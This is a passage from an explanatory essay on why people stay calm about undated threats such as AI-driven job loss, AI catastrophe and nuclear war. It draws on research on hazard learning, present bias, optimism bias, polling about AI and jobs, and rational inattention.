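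People seem to reason roughly as Sozou supposed. Luhmann and Bixter asked 43 students about six everyday situations, such as whether an open place on a college course would still be open after a further wait. The students answered on an unnumbered scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and the researchers converted the answers to probabilities. The average was 0.48 when the situation had already lasted a short time and 0.53 when it had lasted a long time. The effect is small, but it is in the direction Sozou's model requires.

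### When the hazard grows

Sozou's rule fails if the hazard rate rises while the person is learning about it. Human mortality is the most familiar case. An 85-year-old is more likely to die in the next year than a younger adult, despite having survived longer. Halevy models this with people who don't know how frail they are. Each year a person survives is evidence that they are fairly robust, but they are also a year older. Whether their estimated risk goes up or down depends on which effect is stronger.

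The same contest decides how to read quiet years under a technological threat. Suppose the hazard rate starts at an unknown level, with Sozou's distribution and mean $k$, and then grows at a steady rate $g$ because the technology is becoming more powerful. After $t$ quiet years the estimate of the current hazard rate is

$$\frac{ke^{gt}}{1+k(e^{gt}-1)/g}$$

This estimate rises as long as $g$ is greater than the estimate. If someone thinks the hazard rate is 5% and growing by more than 5% a year, each quiet year should make them more worried about the next. With a starting estimate of 5% and growth of 20% a year, ten quiet years raise the estimate to about 14%. Without growth, they would lower it to 3.3%.

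The growth rate is a guess, and nobody has measured it for AI. But the rule shows that "nothing has happened yet" reassures only someone who believes the danger is roughly constant. Few people who worry about AI believe that, because they fear systems more capable than today's. Years in which no such system existed are little evidence about what one would do.

### Does an uncertain hazard excuse a change of mind?

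Sozou's result may seem to imply that changing one's mind is rational, because careful reasoning about unknown hazards produces the hyperbolic formula, and that formula produces changes of mind.

Saito (2015), in *A Relationship between Risk and Time Preferences*, proves that this doesn't follow. If people discount the future only because a promised good might be lost before its date, and they weigh outcomes by their probabilities in the standard way, they never reverse a preference as time passes. This holds whatever pattern the hazard follows, provided that today's good is certain and the chance of getting a later one falls steadily towards zero.

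The $100 and the $200 show why. Let $k$ be 0.5 again, but now as the estimated hazard rate for the rewards. Today, the chance that a reward survives six years is 1/4, and the chance that it survives nine is 1/5.5. So if the $100 survives to its date, the $200 has a 73% chance of surviving the remaining three years, which makes it worth $145 on that date. The person therefore plans to wait for the $200. Six years pass and both rewards are still there. By Sozou's rule, the estimated hazard rate has fallen from 0.5 to 0.125, and the chance of surviving three more years is 1/(1 + 0.375), which is still 73%, so the person still waits. Someone who takes the $100 at that point is still using the old hazard rate of 0.5 and has not lowered it after six years without a loss.

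Dasgupta and Maskin similarly argue that, in Sozou's model, a person who planned in February to do their tax return on 1 April would become even more determined to do it as the date approached. Saito's proof implies that they would be just as determined as before, because the February plan already allowed for what they would know by April. Either way, Sozou's model can't explain why people often put the task off at the last minute.

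Dasgupta and Maskin have a different explanation, in which the uncertainty is about when a reward will arrive. They imagine a blackbird choosing between watching a raspberry bush, which will probably ripen soon, and a richer blackberry bush, which will probably ripen later. Either might ripen early. As days pass without early blackberries, the bird becomes less likely to get the larger reward soon, and at some point it does better by switching to the raspberries. Saito accepts that his theorem doesn't cover this case. But the explanation depends on each outcome having a likely date and some chance of coming before it. A harm with a constant hazard rate has no likely date, so there is no chance of early arrival to fade as time passes, and the explanation gives little support to someone who keeps postponing protection against it.

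There is also direct evidence that doubt about the future explains only part of people's impatience. Takahashi, Ikeda and Hasegawa, in *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards*, gave 31 students in Tokyo imaginary choices between 1,000 yen after a delay of between one week and 25 years and a smaller sum at once. They then asked how sure the students were that they would really get the delayed money. This confidence fell hyperbolically with delay, as Sozou had supposed, and faster-falling confidence went with steeper discounting. But a student's aversion to that doubt did not significantly predict how steeply they discounted, and the researchers concluded that caution alone didn't account for it. (Luhmann and Bixter object that the students had been told to think back to their earlier choices when giving the probabilities, which could have created a link between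 the two.)

### Many people want bad things over with

Discounting, steady or not, implies that people should want to put off anything unpleasant. Often they don't.

In *Dread and the Disvalue of Future Pain*, Story, Vlaev and colleagues (2013) had 35 people choose between painful electric shocks to the hand at different times, up to about 15 minutes ahead, and then gave them the shocks they chose. The analysis excluded two people because the shocks didn't bother them. The remaining 33 chose the later shocks only 29% of the time, while someone who didn't care about timing would have chosen them half the time. In about a third of all choices, they took the larger number of shocks. Eight people always took the sooner shocks, however many there were. Among the other 25, twelve leaned towards sooner pain, four leaned towards later pain, seven showed no preference about timing, and two changed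 direction as the delay grew.

The usual explanation for why people bring losses forward is dread, the unpleasantness of waiting for something bad, and Sun, Ma and colleagues (2022) defend it in *Waiting is painful*. Story and colleagues also asked 30 people about imaginary dental appointments up to eight months away. Painful appointments seemed worse the further off they were, though each extra stretch of waiting added less than the one before.

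People tend to prefer losing money later, but a large minority do not. In *Behavioral effects in time preference for losses* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), Chinese students chose between paying different small sums at different dates within about three months, and then had to make one of the payments. The researchers first found pairs of losses that each student considered equally bearable. In 61% of these pairs the earlier loss was smaller, as discounting implies, while in the other 39% the student would pay more to be done sooner. Only 42 of the 98 students consistently discounted losses, while 19 consistently did the opposite and 37 went both ways.

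These results make discounting a weak explanation for general calm about future harm, because so many people don't discount harm in the expected direction. But the laboratory harms were certain and had fixed times, and people can't choose to have a harm like nuclear war sooner to get it over with. They can take protective steps sooner, and someone who hates waiting to do an unpleasant task has an extra reason to take those steps today.

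As a group, the students who did discount losses also showed the tax-return pattern. When Fan and colleagues moved both payments further into the future by the same number of days, these students became more willing to accept the sooner, smaller one. They were therefore more inclined to postpone when the smaller payment was close, even though the later one was bigger. Most individual students showed no clear shift, so this is a tendency of only some people.

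### How people handle uncertain dates

Standard theory implies that people should like uncertainty about when a reward will come and dislike it for a harm, because the possible early dates count for more than the late ones. But Chan and Toyoizumi (2025), in *A theory of anticipated surprise for understanding risky intertemporal choices*, describe people as generally averse to uncertain dates even for rewards. Chesson and Viscusi (2003), in *Commonalities in time and ambiguity aversion for long-term risks*, found that many of the business owners and managers they studied also disliked uncertain dates. Those who disliked uncertain timing more also tended to dislike vague probabilities in gambles about storm damage. So an unknown date should, if anything, make a threat feel worse.

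The most useful experiment for undated threats is in a 2019 paper by Dai, Pachur and colleagues. *What the Future Holds and When* asked 124 adults in Berlin to imagine winning €60, €300 or €1,500 and to choose between two ways of receiving it. One paid out after a fixed delay. The other paid out after either 1 month or 11 months, with the odds set so that the average delay was the same. Half the participants read the odds. The other half had to discover them by pressing a key, which showed one possible delay at a time, for as long as they liked.

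People who had read the odds chose the fixed date more often than people who had sampled when an 11-month wait was unlikely, and less often when a 1-month wait was unlikely. In both cases, readers behaved as if the rare delay were more likely than stated, and samplers gave it less weight.

Part of the reason is that people sampled only about six times on average. For the median participant, a delay with a true probability of 10% came up 6% of the time. In a second study with 180 adults, the median participant who sampled freely never saw such a delay. Sampling error doesn't fully explain the difference, though. One group of 60 had to draw exactly ten samples from each option, in the correct proportions, and their choices still differed from those of people who had read the odds.

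These studies are only loosely comparable to undated threats, because participants didn't actually wait, the money was imaginary, and the uncertain outcome was pleasant. Still, most people learn about a threat's hazard rate much as the samplers learned about delays, by living through a few years and seeing what happens. At 5% a year, six years pass without harm about 74% of the time. A person who judges by six harmless years will treat the threat as smaller than it is, and smaller than if they had simply read the rate. Under Sozou's rule, they can lower a 5% estimate only to 3.8% after those six years.

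### Putting off protection that has no deadline

Present bias is most harmful when protection is available and costs something today. Suppose a threat with a hazard rate of 5% a year would cost a person 100,000, and a precaution costing 100 would eliminate it. Each day without the precaution carries an expected loss of 100,000 × 0.05 ÷ 365, or about 13.70.

Someone with no present bias compares paying 100 today with paying 100 tomorrow and running the risk for a day, which together come to 113.70, so they act today. Steady discounting makes no practical difference, because even at 20% a year, delaying a payment of 100 by one day saves about five cents. With a constant hazard rate, the comparison is the same every day, so a consistent person either acts at once or never does. The very impatient person with a 20% discount rate would refuse the precaution only if it cost more than 20,000.

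If everything after today gets a weight of 0.8, acting today still costs 100, since the whole cost falls today, but acting tomorrow feels like 0.8 × 113.70, or about 91. So the person puts it off until tomorrow. The next day the sums are the same, and they put it off again. After a year of this, they have run up about 4,900 of expected loss to avoid paying 100, though no single delay cost them more than 14.

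The person keeps delaying because each day they wrongly expect to wait only one more day. If they knew that waiting today meant waiting a whole year, they would compare 100 with 0.8 × 4,900, or about 3,900, and pay at once, even with their present bias. Even a two-day wait would feel like 102, which is worse than paying 100 now. The repeated delay is therefore a mistake by the person's own biased standard, rather than an unusual taste for the present that others ought to respect.

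An unknown date makes the mistake worse. People eventually file their tax returns because 15 April arrives. If a harm had a known date, waiting would be sensible for anyone who could still buy protection just before it. When the date is unknown, people don't know how long they can safely wait.

How common this is depends on how strong present bias is, and estimates vary widely. Reddinger (2025), in *Temptation*, paid online workers to count the zeros in strings of digits and asked them to split 360 strings between a Wednesday and the Wednesday after. They chose on the Monday before and again on the first Wednesday, just before starting work. In the choice he focused on, putting work off also reduced it, so 360 strings on the first Wednesday became 288 a week later. Delay could therefore be sensible in itself, so the sign of present bias was assigning less work to the first Wednesday when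 choosing that day than when choosing on the Monday.

Reddinger estimated a $\beta$ of 0.895 for workers whose choices each had only a one-in-ten chance of counting, as is usual in such experiments. For workers who chose on the Wednesday knowing that this choice would count, he estimated a $\beta$ of 0.281. The results come from 180 workers, and the estimate under certainty is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.19. But even a value two standard errors higher, about 0.66, would be a strong present bias. He also cites two reviews of experiments with real tasks. One puts the average $\beta$ between 0.90 and 0.99 after correcting for bias in the published results, and the other puts it at 0.82.

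The table applies these values to the precaution that costs 100. The last column gives the most a person would pay to take the precaution today if they believed they could take it tomorrow instead.

| Weight on everything after today ($\beta$) | Where the value comes from | How acting tomorrow feels | Decision today | Most they would pay today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No present bias, $r$ = 3% | 113.7 | Act | 62,500 |
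| 0.895 | Reddinger, one-in-ten chance of counting | 101.8 | Act | 117 |
| 0.82 | Review of experiments with real tasks | 93.2 | Wait | 62 |
| 0.8 | Worked example | 91.0 | Wait | 55 |
| 0.281 | Reddinger, certain to count | 31.9 | Wait | 5 |

The threshold between acting and waiting is a present bias of about 0.88, in the middle of the published estimates. So a present bias that looks mild in the laboratory can be enough to stop someone from ever taking a precaution worth hundreds of times its cost. Reddinger's result under certainty may also be the most relevant one, because real precautions tend to have the features he combined. An evening course, a form or a payment takes time or money immediately and for certain, while its benefit is avoiding a harm that might not have happened anyway.

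The example assumes that there is a precaution that works and takes little money or effort. Such a precaution sometimes exists against the automation of one's job, and the translator who puts off her evening course every January is making this mistake each year. People usually have no comparable precaution against a nuclear war or an AI takeover, so present bias explains much less of their inaction.

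For a purchase, the simplest remedy is to decide today and pay later. If the person in the example chooses today between paying next Monday and paying next Tuesday, present bias reduces the weight of both future payments equally, so they choose Monday. A standing order or a non-refundable booking then carries out the choice. Dasgupta and Maskin mention an older example, the Christmas savings account, which people once used to keep themselves from spending the money in the summer. However, not everyone who would gain from such an arrangement wants one. Halevy cites experiments in which few people wanted ways to commit themselves in advance, and someone who expects to act tomorrow may see no need for them.

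## Do people think the harm will fall on others?

People can accept that a danger is real and close but stay calm because they expect it to hit others. Psychologists call this comparative optimism, judging oneself less at risk than similar people. It differs from absolute optimism, which is underestimating one's own risk relative to the true figure. Someone who thinks that they and everyone else have a 10% chance of getting cancer shows no comparative optimism, but if the true figure is 30%, they show absolute optimism. Both are forms of optimism bias, the tendency to judge one's own prospects better than the evidence supports.

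### Weinstein's students

In the late 1970s the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked 258 college students to compare their chances of experiencing 42 events with their classmates' chances. *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (1980) reports that, on average, they rated themselves more likely than their classmates to experience the good events, such as owning a home, and less likely to experience the bad ones, such as lung cancer.

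Later researchers usually asked people to rate their chances of an event from −3 (much less likely than the average person) to +3 (much more likely). One student may be safer than average, but a whole group can't be safer than its own average, so the answers should average zero. For harms they typically average below zero, and for three decades most psychologists took this as proof of bias.

Harris and Hahn (2011), in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, showed that people with no bias at all can produce the same result. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, explain how with the example of lung cancer, which about 6% of people in Britain get. Imagine that everyone knows their own future. The 6% who will get the disease circle +3. The other 94% know that their risk is below average, and modestly circle −1. The average answer is

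$$0.06\times 3+0.94\times(-1)=-0.76$$

which a researcher would read as optimism, although nobody has made a mistake. For the answers to balance, the unlucky 6% would have to circle a number nearly 16 times as far from zero as the others did, and the scale stops at 3.

Small samples make this worse because they tend to include too few of the unlucky minority. If a sample of 100 includes five future patients instead of six, the average falls to −0.80. When people must guess how common a rare disease is, they also tend to guess too high, so someone with reassuring evidence about themselves, such as never having smoked, will place themselves further below the average than they should.

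This works in reverse for good events. Most people won't experience a rare piece of good luck, so unbiased answers should look pessimistic, while real optimists should still look optimistic. The experiments in *Egocentrism and Focalism in Unrealistic Optimism (and Pessimism)* found apparent optimism about rare harms and common good events, and apparent pessimism about common harms and rare good events. The proposed explanation is that people think about their own small chance of a rare event and forget that everyone else's chance is small too, which is a mistake but not a self-flattering one.

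Harris and colleagues then ran five studies that controlled for the statistical problems and found no optimism. In two of them, people rated severe outcomes as more likely than neutral ones. A below-zero average on Weinstein's scale is therefore no longer good evidence that people think "it won't happen to me", though the results don't prove that nobody thinks so. *Taking Stock of Unrealistic Optimism*, a review of three decades of research, accepts that the criticisms apply to comparisons between a group and its own average, but argues that they mostly don't affect other kinds of evidence.

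### Good news and bad news

*How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality* (Sharot, Korn and Dolan, 2011) provides the best-known evidence of another kind. Nineteen people in a brain scanner estimated their chance of experiencing each of 80 misfortunes, such as robbery or Alzheimer's disease. After each estimate, they saw the average probability for someone living in similar circumstances. Later they estimated all 80 again.

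The researchers give the example of cancer, for which the average was 30%. Someone who first said 40% might come down to 31%, nearly the whole way to the average, while someone who first said 10% might go up only to 14%, a fifth of the way. Across all the events, each point by which an estimate was too pessimistic went with a revision of 0.72 points, compared with 0.33 for each point by which it was too optimistic. All 19 people showed a difference in this direction. They remembered the good and bad figures equally well, so forgetting doesn't explain the difference.

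Punit Shah, Harris, Hahn and colleagues objected that unbiased people could also produce this pattern. Suppose two non-smokers correctly believe that their habits halve their odds of getting some disease. The average person's risk is 30%, but one guesses 50% and the other guesses 10%, so both are wrong by 20 points. Halving the odds gives them personal estimates of 33% and 5%. On learning the true average, both should move to 18%. The first lowers her estimate by 16 points, although the average is only 3 points below her original estimate. The second raises his by 12 points, although the average is 25 points above his. In Sharot's experiment, she would seem to have responded strongly to good news and he would seem to have responded weakly to bad news, though both reasoned correctly.

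Garrett and Sharot (2017) reply in *Optimistic update bias holds firm* that the artefact matters only if people generally have evidence that their own risk is below average. Shah's simulation gave almost everyone such evidence. In real data from 32 people, the odds they gave for themselves averaged 1.12 times the odds they gave for others. This is statistically indistinguishable from a ratio of 1, at which the artefact disappears. The asymmetry also remained when they classed news as good or bad by comparing it with each person's guess about the average.

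Garrett and Sharot pointed out that if most of the events are rare, people have more room to overestimate their probability than to underestimate it. In their simulations with such events, randomly generated answers always produced false optimism about harms and false pessimism about good events. They ran a new study using everyday events over the next month, with probabilities centred on 50%, and found an optimistic asymmetry for both good and bad events.

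A team including Shah, Harris and Hahn then reported the same asymmetry for neutral events, which people neither want nor fear. This would mean that the asymmetry had nothing to do with hope. Garrett and Sharot (2023), in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, asked 100 people about events such as buying laundry detergent in the next two weeks and found no asymmetry. They also reanalysed the other team's four experiments and found the asymmetry consistently in only the first.

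*Is depression associated with reduced optimistic belief updating?* is especially useful because both sides have spent years defending their own positions and Shah was one of the researchers. Healthy participants revised their estimates of harms by an average of 12.5 points after good news and 8.0 after bad news. Participants with depression revised theirs by similar amounts (10.5 and 11.3). But for good events, healthy participants revised their estimates by 7.8 points after both good and bad news, contradicting Garrett and Sharot's result. If people learned selectively because they wanted a pleasant future, they should have revised their estimates of good events more after good news too.

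People's moderate tendency to learn more from good news about harms than from bad has held up, even in a study with a leading critic on the team, though its cause is still uncertain. This tendency concerns absolute optimism, so someone who learns this way could become too hopeful about everyone's risk, including their own.

### Will AI take other people's jobs?

In surveys about AI and work, Americans seem to show comparative optimism, expecting more harm to the country's workers than to themselves. In June 2026, according to Ipsos' *Groundwork Collaborative Survey* (2026), 67% of 1,533 Americans who had or wanted jobs thought AI would make working life worse by cutting jobs and pushing people to produce more. Only 6% of those with jobs said AI would replace their own. Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026) reports that this share was 10% among workers earning under $50,000 and 5%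 among high earners, and 12% among Black workers and 4% among white workers. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), 71% of adults also expected AI to mean fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024.

But the gap between 67% and 6% comes partly from how Ipsos asked the questions. Its question about the economy combined job losses with pressure at work in one answer, and the only other answer was that AI would improve the worker experience. The question about people's own jobs offered five answers. Besides the 6% who expected to be replaced, 12% thought AI would make some of their tasks harder and 12% thought it would make their work less satisfying, so 30% in all expected AI to harm them at work. Comparing 67% with 30% is much fairer, though the difference is still large.

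Another of the five answers, chosen by 34%, was that AI "is unlikely to replace my job" but will improve it. A worker who saw a 30% chance of being replaced could honestly choose that answer.

How many workers seem worried about their own jobs depends heavily on the wording.

| Source | What workers said | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, most surveys from 2023 to early 2026 | Technology is very likely to eliminate my job | 5 years | 3–4% |
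| Ipsos, June 2026 | AI will replace my job | Not stated | 6% |
| Gallup, February 2026 | Technology is likely to eliminate my job | 5 years | 18% |
| Gallup, August 2026 | I worry that technology will make my job obsolete | "Near future" | 27% |
| *What is Work For?*, October 2026 | AI is certain, very likely or somewhat likely to replace my job | 10 years | 40% of white-collar workers, 29% of manual and service workers |

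The lowest figures come from Gallup's surveys of employees. LatestLY's *AI adoption in American workplaces increases amid growing concerns over job displacement* reports the 18%, up from 15% in 2025. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports the 27%, up seven points in a year. Gallup's August poll included only 507 workers, so a good part of that rise could be chance. The figure was already 22% in Gallup (2023).

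The share of people who fear AI could put them out of work rises from under half to 53% when the question also covers anyone they live with, according to Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026).

*What is Work For?* (2026) also gives evidence against the idea that workers feel generally immune. The white-collar workers who feel most threatened are in the occupations that early evidence suggests may be automated first. Workers motivated mainly by status are highly concerned about their own jobs and less concerned about AI's wider effects on society, which is the reverse of the supposed pattern.

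### When the gap must be an error

If 30% of jobs will go, are workers wrong when only 6% expect to lose theirs? It depends on what the other 94% believe. Let $p_i$ be worker $i$'s correctly judged chance of losing their job. Across $N$ workers, the expected share of people losing their jobs is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i$$

which is the average of all their individual risks. This is true whether AI replaces workers a few at a time or all at once. So if workers expect 30% of them to lose their jobs, the risks they assign to themselves should also average 30%. The share who say "AI will replace my job" can be almost anything, because a person normally says that only when they think it more likely than not.

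| What workers believe about their own risk | Share who say AI will replace their job | Average own risk | Consistent with 30% of workers losing their jobs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone says 30% | 0% | 30% | Yes |
| 6% say 90%, the rest say 26% | 6% | 30% | Yes |
| 30% are certain, the rest say zero | 30% | 30% | Yes |
| 6% say 90%, the rest say 5% | 6% | 10% | No |

With 6% expecting replacement, workers' average estimate of their own risk could be anywhere from 3% to 53%, so Ipsos' figures can't show that American workers are wrong about themselves. A pollster would have to ask each worker how likely they are to lose their job to AI by a given date, and what share of today's workers will lose theirs by then. If the answers averaged 10% for themselves and 30% for everyone, that would be an error.

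Even so, it would be hard to say which workers were mistaken. Any one of them might have good reasons for thinking their job was safer than most, and the averages show only that they can't all be right. Nor would they show whether workers were underestimating their own risk or overestimating everyone else's.

Employers can also cut jobs without dismissing anyone, by not replacing people who retire. If they cut 30 jobs out of 100 and 18 of those belong to people who were retiring anyway, only 12 workers lose their jobs. The other 18 cuts hurt younger people who are looking for work. A 60-year-old can therefore reasonably expect far fewer jobs in 20 years without worrying about her own.

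Some direct evidence suggests that workers are too optimistic about automation. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025) cites a 2023 study by Lergetporer and colleagues in which workers underestimated how much of their occupation's work machines could do, and changed their training plans when they learned the figures. This is absolute optimism, because it is measured against an outside estimate. But that estimate is a forecast, and employers don't always replace workers whose tasks a machine could do.

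### How many jobs has AI taken so far?

Few people have lost work to AI yet. In the summer of 2026, the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned a YouGov survey of 1,250 employed Americans (*ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now*, Fortune, 2026). About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, while 6% said they had got a job that didn't exist before AI, and 9% said they had got a promotion they linked to it.

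The survey left out people who were unemployed at the time, but that probably doesn't change the result much. Unemployment was 4.1%, so even if a quarter of the unemployed had lost their jobs to AI, the total share of people who had done so would rise only to about 4%. People may also wrongly blame AI for losing a job, or not realize that AI was the cause.

A loss of 3% over about three and a half years is a hazard rate of roughly 0.85% a year. At a constant rate, a typical worker would have about an 8% chance of losing a job to AI in the next ten years, and would be right to say it probably wouldn't happen. For 30% of workers to lose their jobs in ten years, the rate would have to be about four times as high, or start at 0.85% and grow by about 30% a year. Someone who expects AI to keep improving quickly shouldn't treat the past three years as a guide to the next ten.

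Job losses to AI can seem common even when few workers have lost a job to it. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) cites an August poll of young adults in which more than a quarter had lost a job to AI or knew someone who had. This fits Dixon's figure quite well, because if 3% of workers have lost a job to AI, a group of ten workers has about a 26% chance of including at least one of them. People therefore hear about many losses besides their own, and may correctly conclude that AI is costing jobs and that theirs is probably safe for now.

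### A harm that would strike everyone

Comparative optimism depends on the harm falling on some people and not others. Some workers will keep their jobs whatever AI does, so each worker can hope to be one of them. If an AI takeover killed everybody, everyone's risk would be the same, apart from the chance of dying of something else first. Every correct answer on Weinstein's scale would then be zero. Harris and colleagues similarly note that the artefacts they describe appear only when people have some information that sets them apart from the average.

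Nuclear war is an intermediate case, because someone far from any target might survive. Comparative optimists would expect a war but also expect to live through it. The Americans in Fiske's review instead grew more pessimistic about their own survival between the 1950s and the early 1980s, yet most of them still seldom worried. Their calm therefore didn't come from believing that the bombs would kill only other people.

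People could show absolute optimism even about a harm that would hit everyone, by underestimating the chance that it will happen at all. Suppose someone repeatedly reads two equally credible forecasts of an AI catastrophe, 10% and 30%, one after the other. If they learn at the rates in Sharot, Korn and Dolan's experiment, their estimate will end up moving between about 12% and 18%, whereas someone who gave both forecasts equal weight would arrive at 20%. This assumes that people learn about an AI catastrophe the way they learn about robbery and cancer, which nobody has shown.

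The effect's small size also limits what it can explain. Someone who puts a risk at 15% when the evidence supports 20% still believes in a serious threat. And absolute optimism can't explain why people stay calm when their estimates are already high, like the quarter of American voters who thought AI would probably cause human extinction but ranked other issues above it. It may help explain why the rest thought extinction unlikely, if they were wrong.

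People might also be calm because they trust someone else to solve the problem. Most Americans in the early 1950s trusted their military to protect them from a nuclear attack, which probably explains much of their calm. Trust explains calm about AI much less well, because most Americans now have little trust in the leaders of AI companies and think the government has regulated AI too little. Some may still assume that somebody competent will step in before it's too late, perhaps because that is comforting to believe.

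A poll could test this by asking people how likely a catastrophe would be if governments and companies did nothing more to prevent it, and then how likely they think it really is. People who trust others to fix the problem should give a high answer to the first question and a low one to the second. Absolute optimists should give low answers to both. Anyone who gives high answers to both and is still calm must be calm for another reason.

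## Is it sensible to give an undated threat little attention?

Some people are calm about a danger they take seriously because they rarely think about it. This may be sensible, since thinking about it takes time and often doesn't change any decision.

The economist Christopher Sims developed a theory of rational inattention, which means ignoring information because it isn't worth the effort of attending to it. *Implications of rational inattention* (Sims, 2003) borrows from engineering the idea of a communication channel with limited capacity and applies it to people, whose actions can respond to the world only as far as they take in information about it.

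Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, review the work that followed. In one of their simplest examples, a manager has to set a price without knowing the state of the market. She can study the market as closely as she likes, but studying takes effort. On a scale from 0 (she ignores the market) to 1 (she knows all about it), her best level of attention is

$$\xi=\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{\lambda}{2ra^2\sigma^2}\right)$$

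Here $\lambda$ is the cost of taking in information, $\sigma^2$ is her uncertainty before she looks, $a$ is how much the best price changes when the market does, and $r$ is how much a wrong price costs her. If $\lambda$ is large enough relative to the other three, her best level of attention is exactly zero.

That may sound absurd for a catastrophe, where the stakes could hardly be higher. But $r$ measures the loss from acting wrongly, which can be tiny even when the event itself would be terrible. And someone who would do the same things next week whatever happened in the missile talks has an $a$ of zero, so following the talks can't improve any of their decisions. A defence minister's best actions depend heavily on the same talks, so she should follow them closely. (People also read the news out of curiosity or a sense of duty, which the formula leaves out.)

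### An afternoon every August

Threats to a person's income are different, because news about them can change what the person should do. Even then, a little attention usually provides most of the benefit.

Take a 50-year-old bookkeeper who plans to work until 65. Losing her job would cost her 50,000 less if she had retrained first, and retraining costs 12,000. At a hazard rate of 1% a year, she has a 14% chance of losing the job before she retires. Retraining would then save her 7,000 on average, which is less than it costs. At 10% a year the chance is 79% and the average saving is 39,700, so retraining leaves her 27,700 better off. (These sums ignore discounting.)

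She believes the rate is 1%, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it has jumped to 10% since last year. If she doesn't check, she does best not to retrain, because retraining would save her about 10,300 on average, which is less than it costs. If she checks, there is a 10% chance she finds that she should retrain, which would gain her 27,700. Checking is therefore worth about 2,770 to her, and it takes an afternoon.

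She checks every August, because the college enrols students only in September. She has also written down that she will enrol if her employer buys software that does her main tasks or if two firms she knows cut their bookkeepers. Deciding this in advance keeps her from giving too much weight to one frightening headline, and makes it harder to find a new excuse each year, as the translator does.

Suppose she also reads about AI for 15 minutes every day, or 91 hours a year. The daily reading adds nothing to this decision, because nothing she reads in October can change what she does before the following September, and by then she will have learned the same things from the August review.

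Daily reading would help if she could enrol on any day, because a yearly review would catch a jump in risk about six months late on average. Six months at the higher rate would give her a 5% chance of losing the job unprepared, an expected loss of 2,500. Since she expects a jump only one year in ten, daily reading would save her about 250 a year, or less than 3 for each hour she spends.

How often she should look depends on the cost $c$ of a review, the yearly chance $q$ of a jump, and the expected loss $L$ for each year she is late in noticing one. If she reviews every $T$ years, her yearly cost is about $c/T+qLT/2$, which is lowest when

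$$T=\sqrt{\frac{2c}{qL}}$$

If an afternoon is worth 60 to her, $q$ is 0.1 and $L$ is 5,000, then $T$ is 0.49 years, so she should check about twice a year. Because of the square root, a danger that is four times as likely to change needs checking only twice as often. Even if she expected a jump every year, she should check about every eight weeks.

*Inattention to Rare Events* (Maćkowiak and Wiederholt, 2011) mentions a similar 2006 model by the economist Ricardo Reis, in which people pay a fixed cost to catch up completely and choose how long to wait before doing so.

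### Nobody knows what attention is worth without looking

The bookkeeper could work all this out only because she already had a rough idea of the danger. If she had put the chance of a jump at 0.1%, a review would have seemed worth about 28, less than the 60 the afternoon costs her. She would have skipped it, and so would never have found out that her estimate was wrong.

Maćkowiak and colleagues accept this weakness. Their theory can allow for mistaken starting beliefs, but those beliefs do extra damage because they also send people's attention to the wrong places. They expect the theory to fit best where people make the same decision many times. A personnel manager who reads hundreds of CVs a day learns which lines matter. A driver knows where to look for road signs, but probably not where to look when the car in front punctures a tyre and spins out of control. A threat that can strike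 only once is more like the spinning car, because people have no chance to learn from repetition.

It is sensible to give an undated threat somewhat more attention than one's best guess seems to justify, and a little doubt about that guess is enough to make this worthwhile. If the bookkeeper thinks there is a 5% chance that her 0.1% is badly wrong and the true figure is 10%, her overall chance of a jump rises to 0.6%. The review is then worth about 165, nearly three times its cost. That much doubt is reasonable about AI, because the public, the experts and the best forecasters all recently underestimated its progress.

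People also don't always choose what they attend to. The reviewers admit that news and advertisements often grab people's attention. They also cite a study in which investors logged in to their accounts less after the market fell, which looks more like avoiding bad news than saving effort.

### The missing page in the manual

A person can stop following a threat and still have a plan for it. When an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, the staff had to vent a reactor to prevent an explosion. The emergency manual had no instructions for doing so without electricity, and their attempts to improvise failed.

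Maćkowiak and Wiederholt show how such a gap can result from a sensible use of limited attention. In their model, people plan for normal times and for a rare event but can't think both through fully. They do best to divide their thinking so that the probability of each situation times the expected loss from acting badly in it is the same for both. If the rare event is 1,000 times less likely than normal times, the expected loss from their mistakes in it will be 1,000 times as large.

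The lack of a date excuses less neglect than it might seem to. A threat with a 5% chance of arriving each year has about a 40% chance of arriving within ten years. The ten-year figure is the relevant one for planning, because someone who spends a weekend deciding how the family would manage without one income can use the written plan for years. Few people have to repeat that weekend, whereas following the news takes continuing attention.

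Ignoring a threat may be sensible for one person but bad for everyone else. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt find that limited liability makes people prepare even less for rare events, because it caps their own losses when things go badly wrong. Under reasonable assumptions, someone choosing on behalf of society would want them to think more about unusual times, even if that meant thinking less about normal ones. The operator of a nuclear reactor can't defend ignoring its safety as a private citizen can, because the operator's neglect could harm the neighbours.

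### Does one worry crowd out another?

People sometimes defend inattention by saying that they have enough to worry about already. This assumes what psychologists call the finite pool of worry, the hypothesis that more worry about one danger leaves less for others. The idea goes back to work by Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer in 1991, and Elke Weber made it well known in 2006 when she used it to help explain why global warming didn't frighten people more.

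Covid-19 was a severe test of whether new worries displace old ones, because it gave almost everyone something new to worry about. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. They found little evidence that concern about climate change had fallen, and respondents rated climate change as a bigger threat than the virus. Because the same people answered both times, a change in who took part can't have hidden a decline. The surveys could still have missed a dip between them, and people in other countries might have reacted differently.

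The review *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, however, cites evidence that worry about climate change, online discussion of it and attention to news about it decreased during the pandemic, and that worry also falls during armed conflicts. It calls the evidence for the hypothesis mixed. This may be because people's time for a subject is strictly limited but their worry isn't, so they can stop discussing a danger for months and still call it serious when asked.

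People who write about AI have also disagreed on this question. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that in 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI was already doing harm. They and other critics feared that talk of extinction would draw concern away from problems such as bias and misinformation.

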